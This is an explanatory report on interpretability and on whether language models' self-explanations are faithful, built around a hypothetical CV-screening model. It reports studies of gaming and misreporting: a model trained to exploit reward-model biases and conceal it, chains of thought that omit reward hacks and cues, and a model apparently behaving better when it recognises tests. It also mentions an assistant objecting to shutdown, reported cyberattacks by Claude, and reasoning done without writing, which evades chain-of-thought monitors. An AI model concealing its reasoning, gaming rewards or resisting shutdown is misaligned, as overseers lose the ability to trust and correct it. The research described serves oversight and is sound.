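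The method has also helped to fix a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language well before the model switched to it, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

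### An audit for a hidden motivation

For a harder test, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from earlier auditing experiments, in which Anthropic had deliberately given the model a hidden motivation. Its training text included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the models that score responses during training. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so.

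An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. It succeeded only if it found the root cause of the odd behaviours, which was that the model had learned about these biases and was exploiting them. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with NLAs succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs without access to the training data, while agents without NLAs succeeded in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

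In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate and applied the NLA to the response. The NLA's descriptions attributed the chocolate to known biases of reward models. SAEs revealed features for individual quirks, including the chocolate, but not for the idea that connected them.

That is at least a fourfold improvement, but agents with NLAs still failed in at least 85% of runs. There are also reasons to be cautious about the result. The NLA was trained only on generic text, but both of its models started as copies of the altered model, so they already had some knowledge of the fictional study. An NLA at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also extended an earlier grading rubric to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, because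 they considered the old one unfair to such evidence. That seems reasonable, but the change probably favoured NLAs. When agents could search the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, they often found the study almost immediately and the NLA added nothing.

### Invented details and running costs

The descriptions often include false claims. For one text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that the text never mentioned. For the couplet, it quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. More training didn't reduce the rate of false claims.

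Readers can catch an invented quotation by checking the prompt, but they can't look up whether the model took the career gap as a sign of parenthood. If the NLA's description includes that claim, the false quotations are a reason to doubt it. The reconstruction score helps only a little. Deleting true claims from a description usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to settle whether any one claim was true.

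The verbalizer is also a large language model, so its own computation is as hard to follow as the one it describes. It could infer something that the activation doesn't contain, and nobody can tell which part of the activation led to a given sentence. The engineer should therefore treat the verbalizer's output as a hypothesis and test it by editing the CV or altering the activations.

The computation required limits how much anyone can check. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation vector. Describing a 1,000-token CV at a single layer would take half a million tokens, and 300 such CVs would take 150 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to process every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Training an NLA by reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B, an open model much smaller than the leading ones, took a day and a half on 16 H100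 processors.

Simpler tools need much less computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which uses one fixed linear calculation to read out the concepts at a layer. It can't produce made-up quotations because it doesn't write sentences, but it also can't express as much as tools that do.

### Different circuits can fit the same behaviour

Even a perfect copy of the activations might not settle how the model reached its answer. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that produces the behaviour by itself. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether only one such explanation can pass the usual tests. They applied to explanations the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if only one value of it could have produced the data.

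They trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, a function of two inputs that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. There is more than one way to compute it from simpler steps:

- (*A* or *B*) and not (*A* and *B*)
- (*A* and not *B*) or (*B* and not *A*)

The two formulas always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. The network was small enough for the researchers to test every circuit in it, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then counted the consistent ways to match each circuit's neurons to logical steps, and found an average of about 536 such interpretations per circuit. In total, the network had more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

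The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with a formula and looking for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps. They changed the activations of those neurons and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. Both formulas passed this test perfectly, in 159 different arrangements altogether. So interventions, usually the best evidence for a causal explanation, didn't single out one explanation either.

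In a larger set of experiments, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't settle which interpretation to accept, because several circuits can be equally small, and an extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different interpretation.

XOR has only four possible inputs, which may be why so many explanations fit. A language model uses the same weights to handle an enormous variety of text, which should rule out many explanations. The experiments partly support this, since networks that learned several logical functions at once had fewer valid explanations, although the decline levelled off after four functions. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can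 count the circuits in a large language model, so the number of valid explanations there is unknown.

Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may be acceptable if each one predicts and controls the model's behaviour. The differences between them are irrelevant to the applicant if two circuits both lead from the gap to "unreliable" and only use different neurons. But if one circuit runs through "unreliable" and the other through "raising a child", the applicant's complaint depends on which is right.

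Unlike the XOR researchers, the engineer can try new inputs. They could add a line to the CV saying the applicant spent the eighteen months raising a child. This explanation should lower the probability of "reject" if the model had associated the gap with unreliability, but make little difference if it had already associated the gap with raising a child.

### The dispute over full reverse engineering

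For years, many researchers hoped to break a whole network down into parts that people could understand. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that better interpretability could help set limits on the errors a model might make. Explaining one output well doesn't set such a limit, because the next output may depend on something nobody has examined. Amodei also points out that opacity can be a legal barrier, for example in mortgage assessments, where lenders must be able to explain their decisions.

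Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, makes the most optimistic recent case for this goal. He argues that superposition was largely a misreading of the early evidence. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

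His explanation is that neurons grow branches during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". The link between "iy" and "do it yourself" is hard to see without following the neuron through training. If he is right, researchers could study neurons directly, without first using an SAE to untangle them. He calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one job. Even if most neurons have clear jobs, researchers would still have to work out how they combine to produce "reject".

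In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from full reverse engineering over the past year. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that progress towards it had disappointed them. SAE-style methods still had large errors that showed no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts compensate, so the experiment doesn't cleanly show what the disabled part was doing. Models also increasingly use long chains of thought and outside tools, which a method for explaining a single token doesn't cover.

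The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs. It had predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't. It now prefers to start with a practical task and try the simplest method first. Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model recognised the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the pattern from only two contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

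Critics replied that this approach could discourage important science. One commenter on the DeepMind post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical uses of their theories in advance. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers judge every method by its results on a task, methods that score well will survive whether or not they provide understanding. It considers NLAs a failure because their explanations can't be traced to particular parts of an activation and because they may invent the reasoning they are supposed to reveal. The second criticism seems too harsh, given the language-switching case. DeepMind's team had described reverse engineering as one bet among several, not as useless.

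Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team had aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers need to inspect activations directly. Another is that Claude and other systems have seriously misbehaved, including by carrying out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and investigators want to know what led to each incident. Fully explaining the mechanisms has also proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses such translation tools in its monitoring, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

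For a single rejected applicant, the pragmatic approach is probably better. If an NLA or an SAE feature suggests that the model inferred parenthood from the gap, the engineer can test that with a few edits, without understanding the rest of the network. It is harder for an employer to guarantee that parenthood never affects any verdict. Finding one circuit that doesn't use parenthood wouldn't rule out another that does, and ruling out all of them would require something close to a complete account of the network, which neither laboratory now treats as its main goal.

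## Can a model's own account of its reasoning be believed?

Asking a model for its reasons takes one more prompt, while tracing a short text with an attribution graph takes an expert hours. This report has already described two wrong self-explanations, the budget explanation for the rejected CV and Claude 3.5 Haiku's schoolbook account of how it added 36 and 59. But the first case is hypothetical and the second is a single sum, so they don't show how often self-explanations fail. Researchers have been trying to measure that since 2023. Self-explanations look unreliable when an experimenter plants a misleading cue in the prompt, and noticeably more reliable on ordinary questions.

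### Before the answer and after it

A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, which may not be enough for a problem with many steps. A chain of thought gets around this limit by letting later tokens draw on results already in the text. If a CV lists six jobs with overlapping dates, for example, the model can write down the length of each job and then add them up. Reasoning used this way helps cause the verdict on the candidate. A reason the model writes after the verdict can't have caused it, though it may still describe the cause correctly.

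An engineer can test whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought by editing the chain. Suppose a model is screening a CV and its chain contains the words "nine years of experience". The engineer changes "nine" to "two" and lets the model continue from there. If the probability of "reject" jumps, the verdict depends on that line. If it doesn't change, the model may have been drawing on the CV directly. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran tests like this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cutting chains short and inserting mistakes, and found that how much the answer depended on the chain varied a lot from task to task.

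*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) calls this property causal faithfulness and distinguishes it from explanatory faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects what drove the decision. A chain can be causally faithful without being explanatorily faithful. Suppose the career gap makes the model more likely to write "this applicant has never managed a budget", and that sentence then makes "reject" more likely. Editing the sentence would change the verdict, so the sentence did affect the decision. But the model wrote it because of the gap, which the chain never mentions.

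Outsiders often can't run the editing test anyway, because many providers hide the raw chain or show only a summary.

### What training rewards

Developers train models to write a chain of thought mostly because it improves the answer, even though it looks like a record of the computation. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) compare it to the other intermediate results in a neural network, which training shapes only to the extent that they help produce a high-scoring output. Information that matters to a human reader but doesn't improve the score may therefore disappear.

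Suppose a developer trains the screening model on old applications and gives it one point whenever its verdict matches the recruiter's. For one CV, the model writes "the gap suggests childcare, so reject" on one attempt and "no budget experience, so reject" on another. If the recruiter rejected the applicant, both attempts earn the point, whether or not their explanations are accurate. If raters also scored the explanations, only the first would alarm them, so training for approval would favour the second even if the gap had been decisive both times. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, similarly argue that self-explanations sound so convincing because training favours coherent and helpful text and because models tend to agree with the people they are talking to.

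There is some direct evidence that scoring a model's reasoning can make that reasoning less likely to mention reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an analysis from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The analysis used a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. When the model's thoughts were exposed to the scoring, the share of reward hacks that its reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that exposure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

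Rewarding brevity also removes information from a model's written reasoning. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach correct answers with less reasoning. Another model then rated the written reasoning from 0 to 4 on how completely and legibly it set out the steps to the output. On a set of hard science questions, the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps. The loss is modest, but developers have a strong reason to keep shortening the reasoning, since that makes models cheaper to run.

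### The planted-cue experiments

The best-known early evidence came from Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 kinds of multiple-choice question, asking for step-by-step reasoning before each answer. Then they added a cue unrelated to the question. In one version, every worked example at the start of the prompt had "(A)" as the correct answer. In another, the user suggested an answer while claiming to be unsure.

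The cues reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, so they clearly influenced the answers. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the cued answers, and only one mentioned the cue. The rest argued for the wrong answer on other grounds, often persuasively. The engineer's test on the CV followed the same logic.

By 2025 developers were training models to write long chains of thought, and it was reasonable to hope these would leave less out. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two such models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer and a notice that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked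 whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both rates are far higher than one in 426, although the two experiments used different cues and aren't directly comparable. Lack of space doesn't explain the omissions, because Claude's chains that omitted the hint were longer, averaging roughly 2,000 tokens against roughly 1,400 for those that mentioned it.

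Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of further training on correct answers. Mentions of the hints became more common at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. In a separate experiment, they trained models on tasks with a planted flaw that let a wrong answer score points. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six tasks their chains of thought mentioned it less than 2% of the time. So rewarding good answers may help a little, but it can also produce a model that almost always relies on something it rarely mentions.

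These experiments show that a self-explanation can omit a decisive cause, but they don't establish how often self-explanations are unfaithful in general. The cues were chosen because they were irrelevant or slightly embarrassing, and a model might describe its use of ordinary evidence much more accurately. The score also counts only cases where the cue changed the answer, so a model that mentioned every cue, whether or not it had an effect, would get a perfect score.

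Tests of this kind are also harder to use on newer models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the tests depend on cues changing a model's answers, or on errors in its reasoning, and both become rarer as models improve. If the professor's opinion doesn't affect the model's answer, the tester has nothing to measure. They quote the model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic states that it lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

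### Predicting the model from its explanation

Mayne and colleagues start from the premise that a correct explanation of how a model decides should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case.

In the CV case, an observer learns that the model rejected the applicant and has to guess its verdict on a second CV, which is identical except that it has no career gap. If the model's explanation was "no budget experience", the observer will guess "reject", because the second CV doesn't mention a budget either. If the explanation was "the career gap", the observer will guess "advance". The model's probability of rejecting the second CV is 0.21, so the guess based on the career gap will usually be right.

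To do this at scale, the researchers turned the records in seven datasets into yes-or-no questions. Some were about whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee was about to leave, and others were moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. A model answered each question and explained its answer. Five other models then each predicted how the first model would answer a related question, once without the explanation and once with it.

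If the related question is too different from the original, the observer needs facts that the explanation doesn't contain. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model that explains why a hummingbird weighs more than a pea, followed by a question about whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. If a program invents the changes, the result may make no sense. When applied to breast-cancer records, the method that Matton and colleagues used produced medically inconsistent patients. For the datasets of people and patients, Mayne and colleagues therefore used other real records that differed from the original in at most two features.

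They call their measure normalized simulatability gain, or NSG. Let *A*₀ be the observers' accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ their accuracy with it. Then

NSG = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

Suppose the explanations raise the observers' accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79. The gain is 0.09 and the largest possible gain was 0.30, so NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. The explanations have reduced the observers' errors by a net 30%. An explanation can also lead an observer to abandon a correct guess, so a net gain of nine correct guesses in a hundred could come from twelve errors corrected and three introduced.

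Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations helped observers. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, equivalent to accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The result held when observers saw the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users. Within Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, larger models gave more helpful explanations, but the company-hosted models showed no clear trend. Making a model reason for longer helped only slightly.

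Any sensible commentary on heart disease might help an observer guess what a model thinks about heart disease, so Mayne and colleagues tested whether the model's own explanation helps more. They replaced it with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations consistently helped more, even when the other model was stronger. They attribute the difference to privileged self-knowledge.

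That seems right if it means only that the explanations contain information specific to the model. They could contain it even if the model doesn't inspect its own computation. The same weights produce both the explanation and the next verdict, so a model that associates gaps with unreliability is likely to write about reliability and to reject the next applicant with a gap. The explanation would predict the verdict because both result from that association.

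The failures are harder to dismiss. For between 5% and 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong guess. The rate was about 15% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one of the moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 could carry straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It carried straight on, and explained that with equal numbers it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the two groups, it swerved. (The features most associated with misleading explanations were mostly not sex or race, however.)

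If a 7% rate carried over to hiring, an employer with 300 applications would have about 20 such explanations, and they would read like the others.

### Is predictive value the same as faithfulness?

An explanation can help people predict a model's answers and still be wrong about how the model reached them. Anyone who believed Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 would correctly predict its answers to other sums. An explanation can also help with prediction without naming any criterion. If the model writes that an application was "a close call", an observer may guess that a small change would reverse the verdict. That guess will often be right, but the observer still won't know which criteria the model used.

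Low NSG scores may also understate how faithful explanations are. "The career gap counted against you" may be faithful yet not help an observer predict the effect of a different hobby and a different postcode, so NSG would show no benefit. And if the program samples its verdicts at random, nobody can predict them perfectly. For the original CV, where the probability of "reject" is 0.62, the best possible guess is right only 62% of the time, so even an ideal explanation couldn't bring NSG to 1.

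So NSG is best read as evidence about the weaker kind of faithfulness, which concerns what facts in the input made a difference. It can't distinguish between two interpretations of the career gap unless they would lead to different verdicts on at least one CV in the test.

NSG is also an average over thousands of explanations. It can justify some confidence in a model's explanations generally, but it can't show whether the one given to the applicant is misleading. Checking that still requires editing the CV and running the model again.

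### Reports that follow the wording

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, got a much less encouraging result with a different kind of self-report. Grok 4, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission and gave a new reason each time. With each action, the models also had to rate their own state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Szeider treats these ratings only as outputs, without assuming anything about feelings.

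The models could also use a tool that supposedly reset their "internal processing state to baseline" but only returned a message announcing that the reset was complete. Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points immediately after its use, with drops ranging from 0.38 for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the ratings tracked progress on the task, the tool should not have changed them. None of the 200 runs succeeded at the task. A neutral tool for checking the system's status had consistently smaller effects, and no effect for Claude Opus 4.5.

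Szeider then separated the tool's description from the message it returned. The soothing description paired with a neutral message lowered the ratings by 1.29 points, about as much as the full version. In two of the four models, the effect persisted despite an instruction to ignore such language and report only whether submissions were succeeding.

This is a good reason to distrust a model's statements about how a task is going. It is weaker evidence against the reasons a model gives for its decisions, which Szeider didn't test. Even the ratings may have been faithful, because reading about a reset changes a model's activations and the ratings may have tracked that change correctly. Szeider acknowledges this but argues that the reports are an unreliable guide to the task either way. The employer still has some cause for concern, because the model might start describing its verdicts as fairer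 if someone added a "fairness check" step that did nothing.

### Do the tests suit self-explanations?

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that existing tests of faithfulness work on self-explanations. They argue that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process, so genuine introspection is unlikely. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision being explained. Most of the tests involve editing the input and checking whether the output changes, a method the researchers consider unreliable.

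The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a change of verdict after an edit may be chance. If a model has a 0.62 probability of answering "reject", two runs on an identical CV would disagree about 47% of the time. Models can also react to trivial changes such as a missing comma, so an edit may alter the verdict for reasons unrelated to the edit's meaning. A model may also ignore the input and rely on what it absorbed in training. Some models still label the sentiment of a sentence after a tester has removed every word that expressed sentiment.

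The first two objections are really arguments for more careful testing. Repeated runs deal with chance, and comparing an edit with several meaningless ones shows how much of its effect comes from mere sensitivity to wording. The third cuts against the explanations more than the tests, as Herrewijnen and colleagues partly concede. If a model attributes its verdict to certain words and the verdict stays the same without them, the natural conclusion is that the explanation was wrong. (The exception is when the same information appears elsewhere in the prompt, as the career gap did in both the summary and the dates.)

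Their paper explicitly sets aside simulatability, the idea behind NSG, so it isn't a rebuttal of Mayne and colleagues. Real records also avoid much of the problem with unnatural edits. Chance is a bigger worry for NSG, because each model answered each question only once. But random changes of verdict would make the explanations look less useful, and the explanations still helped.

Herrewijnen and colleagues prefer to treat self-explanations as arguments for a person to assess rather than as records of how the model decided. A recruiter given the explanation "no budget experience" could check it against the advert and the CV and decide whether it is a good reason. This is sensible advice when the recruiter makes the final decision, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know why a model made the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues also accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful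 explanation.

### Reasoning that models no longer write down

A chain of thought is most informative when the model can't solve the problem without writing it, but this is becoming less often the case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published measurements in December 2026. In its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

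One test required the model to answer mathematics problems without written working. The problems were graded by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The earlier models AISI had tested could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes at most.

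A recruiter might spend a few minutes on a CV. Time spent on competition mathematics isn't directly comparable to time spent recruiting, but a model like this seems unlikely to need to write anything before reaching a verdict. If it writes a chain of thought anyway, the text may or may not be a fair summary of the unwritten reasoning. The engineer would also learn less from the editing test, because a model that can work out the applicant's experience internally can ignore a false figure in the chain. The measurement shows only what the model can do when it has to reason without writing, not how much it leaves out when it is free to write.

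OpenAI's researchers have studied the causes. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their perplexity after pretraining is lower. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th token of an *N*-token text, it is

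exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ )

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.25 would have a perplexity of 4, and a probability of 0.5 would give a perplexity of 2. Some changes to a model's architecture had a similar effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes text through the same layers several times.

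This is a problem because the main goal of pretraining is to lower perplexity, so the written part of a model's reasoning can shrink even if nobody trains the model to hide it. Wang and colleagues expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

NSG compares an explanation with the model's later behaviour, so it can be used whether or not the model needs its chain of thought. But the 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested were all older than GPT-6 Astra, and explanations of unwritten reasoning may not be as informative.

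### Training for faithful explanations

If ordinary training doesn't reward faithful explanations, developers could reward them directly, but nobody has a set of faithful explanations for the model to copy. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a workaround for simple tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a post. The researchers find a word that influenced the model's answer, insert it into a template sentence that names it as the reason, and train the model on the result. They call these explanations "pseudo-faithful" because they are more likely than the originals to be accurate, but not guaranteed to be. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) pursues a more ambitious goal, training models to describe their internal representations and mechanisms, which is closer to what the engineer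 needs.

Anwar and colleagues avoid the need for examples by rewarding chains of thought that carry information about the output. The model writes several chains *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ for the same prompt *x*, each followed by an output *o*ᵢ. With π for the probability that the model assigns, the reward for chain *i* is

*r*ᵢ = (1/|*o*ᵢ|) × [ log π(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − log( (1/*n*) Σₖ π(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ) ) ]

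where |*o*ᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose the model writes two chains about the CV. After the first, it gives "reject" a probability of 0.9 and answers "reject". After the second, the probability of "reject" would be 0.3. The average is 0.6, so the first chain earns log(0.9/0.6) ≈ 0.41. If both chains had left the probability at 0.62, neither would earn anything, because the verdict wouldn't depend on which one the model had written. A further penalty discourages the model from changing what a given chain leads to, which makes it costly to develop a private code.

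The researchers applied this to the model whose reasoning they had compressed. On the science questions, it recovered 56% of the lost rating for completeness and legibility while keeping 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost rating. They also report that the gains came with more faithful reasoning. But the reward covers only the step from the chain of reasoning to the verdict. If a career gap reliably leads the model to write "no budget experience", and that reliably leads to "reject", the chain can receive a high reward without mentioning the gap.

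To target this omission, Cheah and colleagues insert a word or phrase into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. In one example, the question is why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers "to be helpful". With "secretly" added, it might answer "to take credit", and a faithful explanation should then mention the secrecy. The model earns a reward of 1 if its explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. A model that mentions every insertion therefore gets no reward for those that didn't change its answer, which fixes a weakness of the older hint tests.

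They trained two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and measured the correlation between influence and mention. A score of 0 means that mentions are unrelated to influence and 1 means that they always match. For inserted words, the scores rose from near zero to 0.54 and 0.40. For phrases such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the paper reports 0.66 and 0.61. If both kinds of error are equally common, 0.66 means that about 83% of explanations were right about the phrase. (The paper gives exactly the same two figures for a different form of training, so the scores for inserted words are probably the safer ones to rely on.)

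In that other form of training, the models only had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether an insertion had changed their decision. They became fairly good at this, but their written explanations still failed to mention the insertions. A model can have usable information about what influenced it and leave that information out of its explanation, so at least some unfaithfulness must come from what models have learned to write.

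The researchers determined which insertions mattered before training and didn't check again as the rewarded models changed, so some of the gain may have come from the models' decisions moving closer to the old labels. They also didn't measure whether the models became worse at the tasks. The explanations became shorter, which leaves less for a reader to check.

The biggest limitation is that learning to report one kind of cue barely transferred to another. Llama3.1-8B, trained on inserted words, scored 0.18 on the teacher's opinion, and neither Qwen3-8B nor training in the opposite direction showed the same effect. An employer whose model had learned to report stray adverbs couldn't assume that it would report a career gap. Training on career gaps might well work better, but only for the factors someone thought to include.

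## Can an output be traced back to its training data or sources?

Suppose the engineer has established that the model treats a career gap as a sign of unreliability. Saying that the model "learned this from the data" explains very little until someone identifies the data, because training set the model's weights and the same could be said of almost everything it does. The engineer might suspect recruitment advice that calls gaps a warning sign. But finding such advice in the training data wouldn't prove that it was the source, because the model could have picked up the association from news stories, novels or the employer's own past decisions.

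Training-data attribution makes the claim testable by turning it into a counterfactual. If *f*(*D*) is the probability of "reject" from a model trained on the dataset *D*, the contribution of a document *z* is

*f*(*D*) − *f*(*D* without *z*)

The only direct way to measure this is to train the model twice.

### Removing one document

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 copies of the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 in eight groups of four. The copies in each group were identical for the first 199 of 9,536 training steps. At step 200, three of them each received a different 194-token passage and the fourth received none. One passage was about a real but obscure person, one was about an invented person called Gizmo Harrington, and one was random characters.

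Fifty training steps later, models trained on the passage about either person gave its tokens about 4% more probability than models that hadn't been trained on it. By the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect a difference. This result is more certain for Gizmo Harrington, because the test for the real person could have missed an effect larger than the original one. The researchers also inserted the passages very early, so a document seen near the end of training may leave more of a trace.

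A single document's true contribution may therefore often be close to zero, even though the documents together account for everything the model learned. Measuring contributions this way also takes an extra training run per document, which nobody could afford for a large model.

### Influence functions

Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the counterfactual without retraining. They calculate how the output would change if a document counted very slightly more in training:

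influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

Here θ is the list of the model's weights. The loss *L*(*z*, θ) measures how badly the model predicts the document, and its gradient ∇*L* gives the direction and strength of the document's push on each weight. The Hessian *H* describes how sharply the average loss on the whole training set curves as the weights change, and its inverse converts the push into a movement. Where the curve is sharp, one document barely moves the weights because the rest of the data holds them in place. The gradient ∇*f* measures how much the output changes with each weight.

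Suppose a model has a single weight, ∇*L* is −2 (so raising the weight would improve the model's prediction of the document), *H* is 4, and the output rises by 0.1 for each unit increase in the weight. The influence is then −0.1 × ¼ × (−2) = 0.05. In a training set of 1,000 documents, each document counts for a thousandth of the total, so adding another copy of this one would raise the output by about 0.00005.

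Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply influence functions to large language models, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. Their largest model had 52 billion weights. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for that model it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store or invert. They used an approximation called EK-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers and describes each layer with two much smaller matrices and a set of corrections. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion numbers with about three million.

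Even then, calculating a gradient for every training document would take as much compute as pretraining, so the researchers searched only part of the data, typically about ten million passages.

One of their test cases was a reply from an AI assistant that had been told it was about to be shut down. The assistant objected that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-weight model, the top passage came from a science fiction story in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, is reluctant to part from its crew.

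The engineer wants this kind of answer about career gaps, but it depends on an estimate that may be wrong. The formula assumes that training has reached a single best set of weights, which doesn't happen in large neural networks. Grosse and colleagues therefore checked EK-FAC against a substitute for retraining, in which they calculated how the weights would shift if a document counted slightly more while the model had to stay close to its present weights and predictions. EK-FAC did well on this test, but the test doesn't show what would have happened if the model had never been trained on the document.

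### Comparing the estimates with retrained models

Researchers can test the accuracy of attribution scores on small models, which are practical to retrain. They remove random parts of the training data, retrain the model each time, and compare the actual outputs with those the attribution scores predict. The rank correlation between the two is the linear datamodeling score. A score of 1 means the predictions put the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means they were no better than chance.

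Early results were discouraging. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. They blamed approximation errors, uncertainty about whether training had converged, and the fact that changing a model's weights doesn't necessarily change its behaviour.

A more recent comparison shows how much the choice of method matters. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, further trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times on reduced data:

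| Method | What it uses | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few saved stages of the run | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The final weights | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The final weights, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

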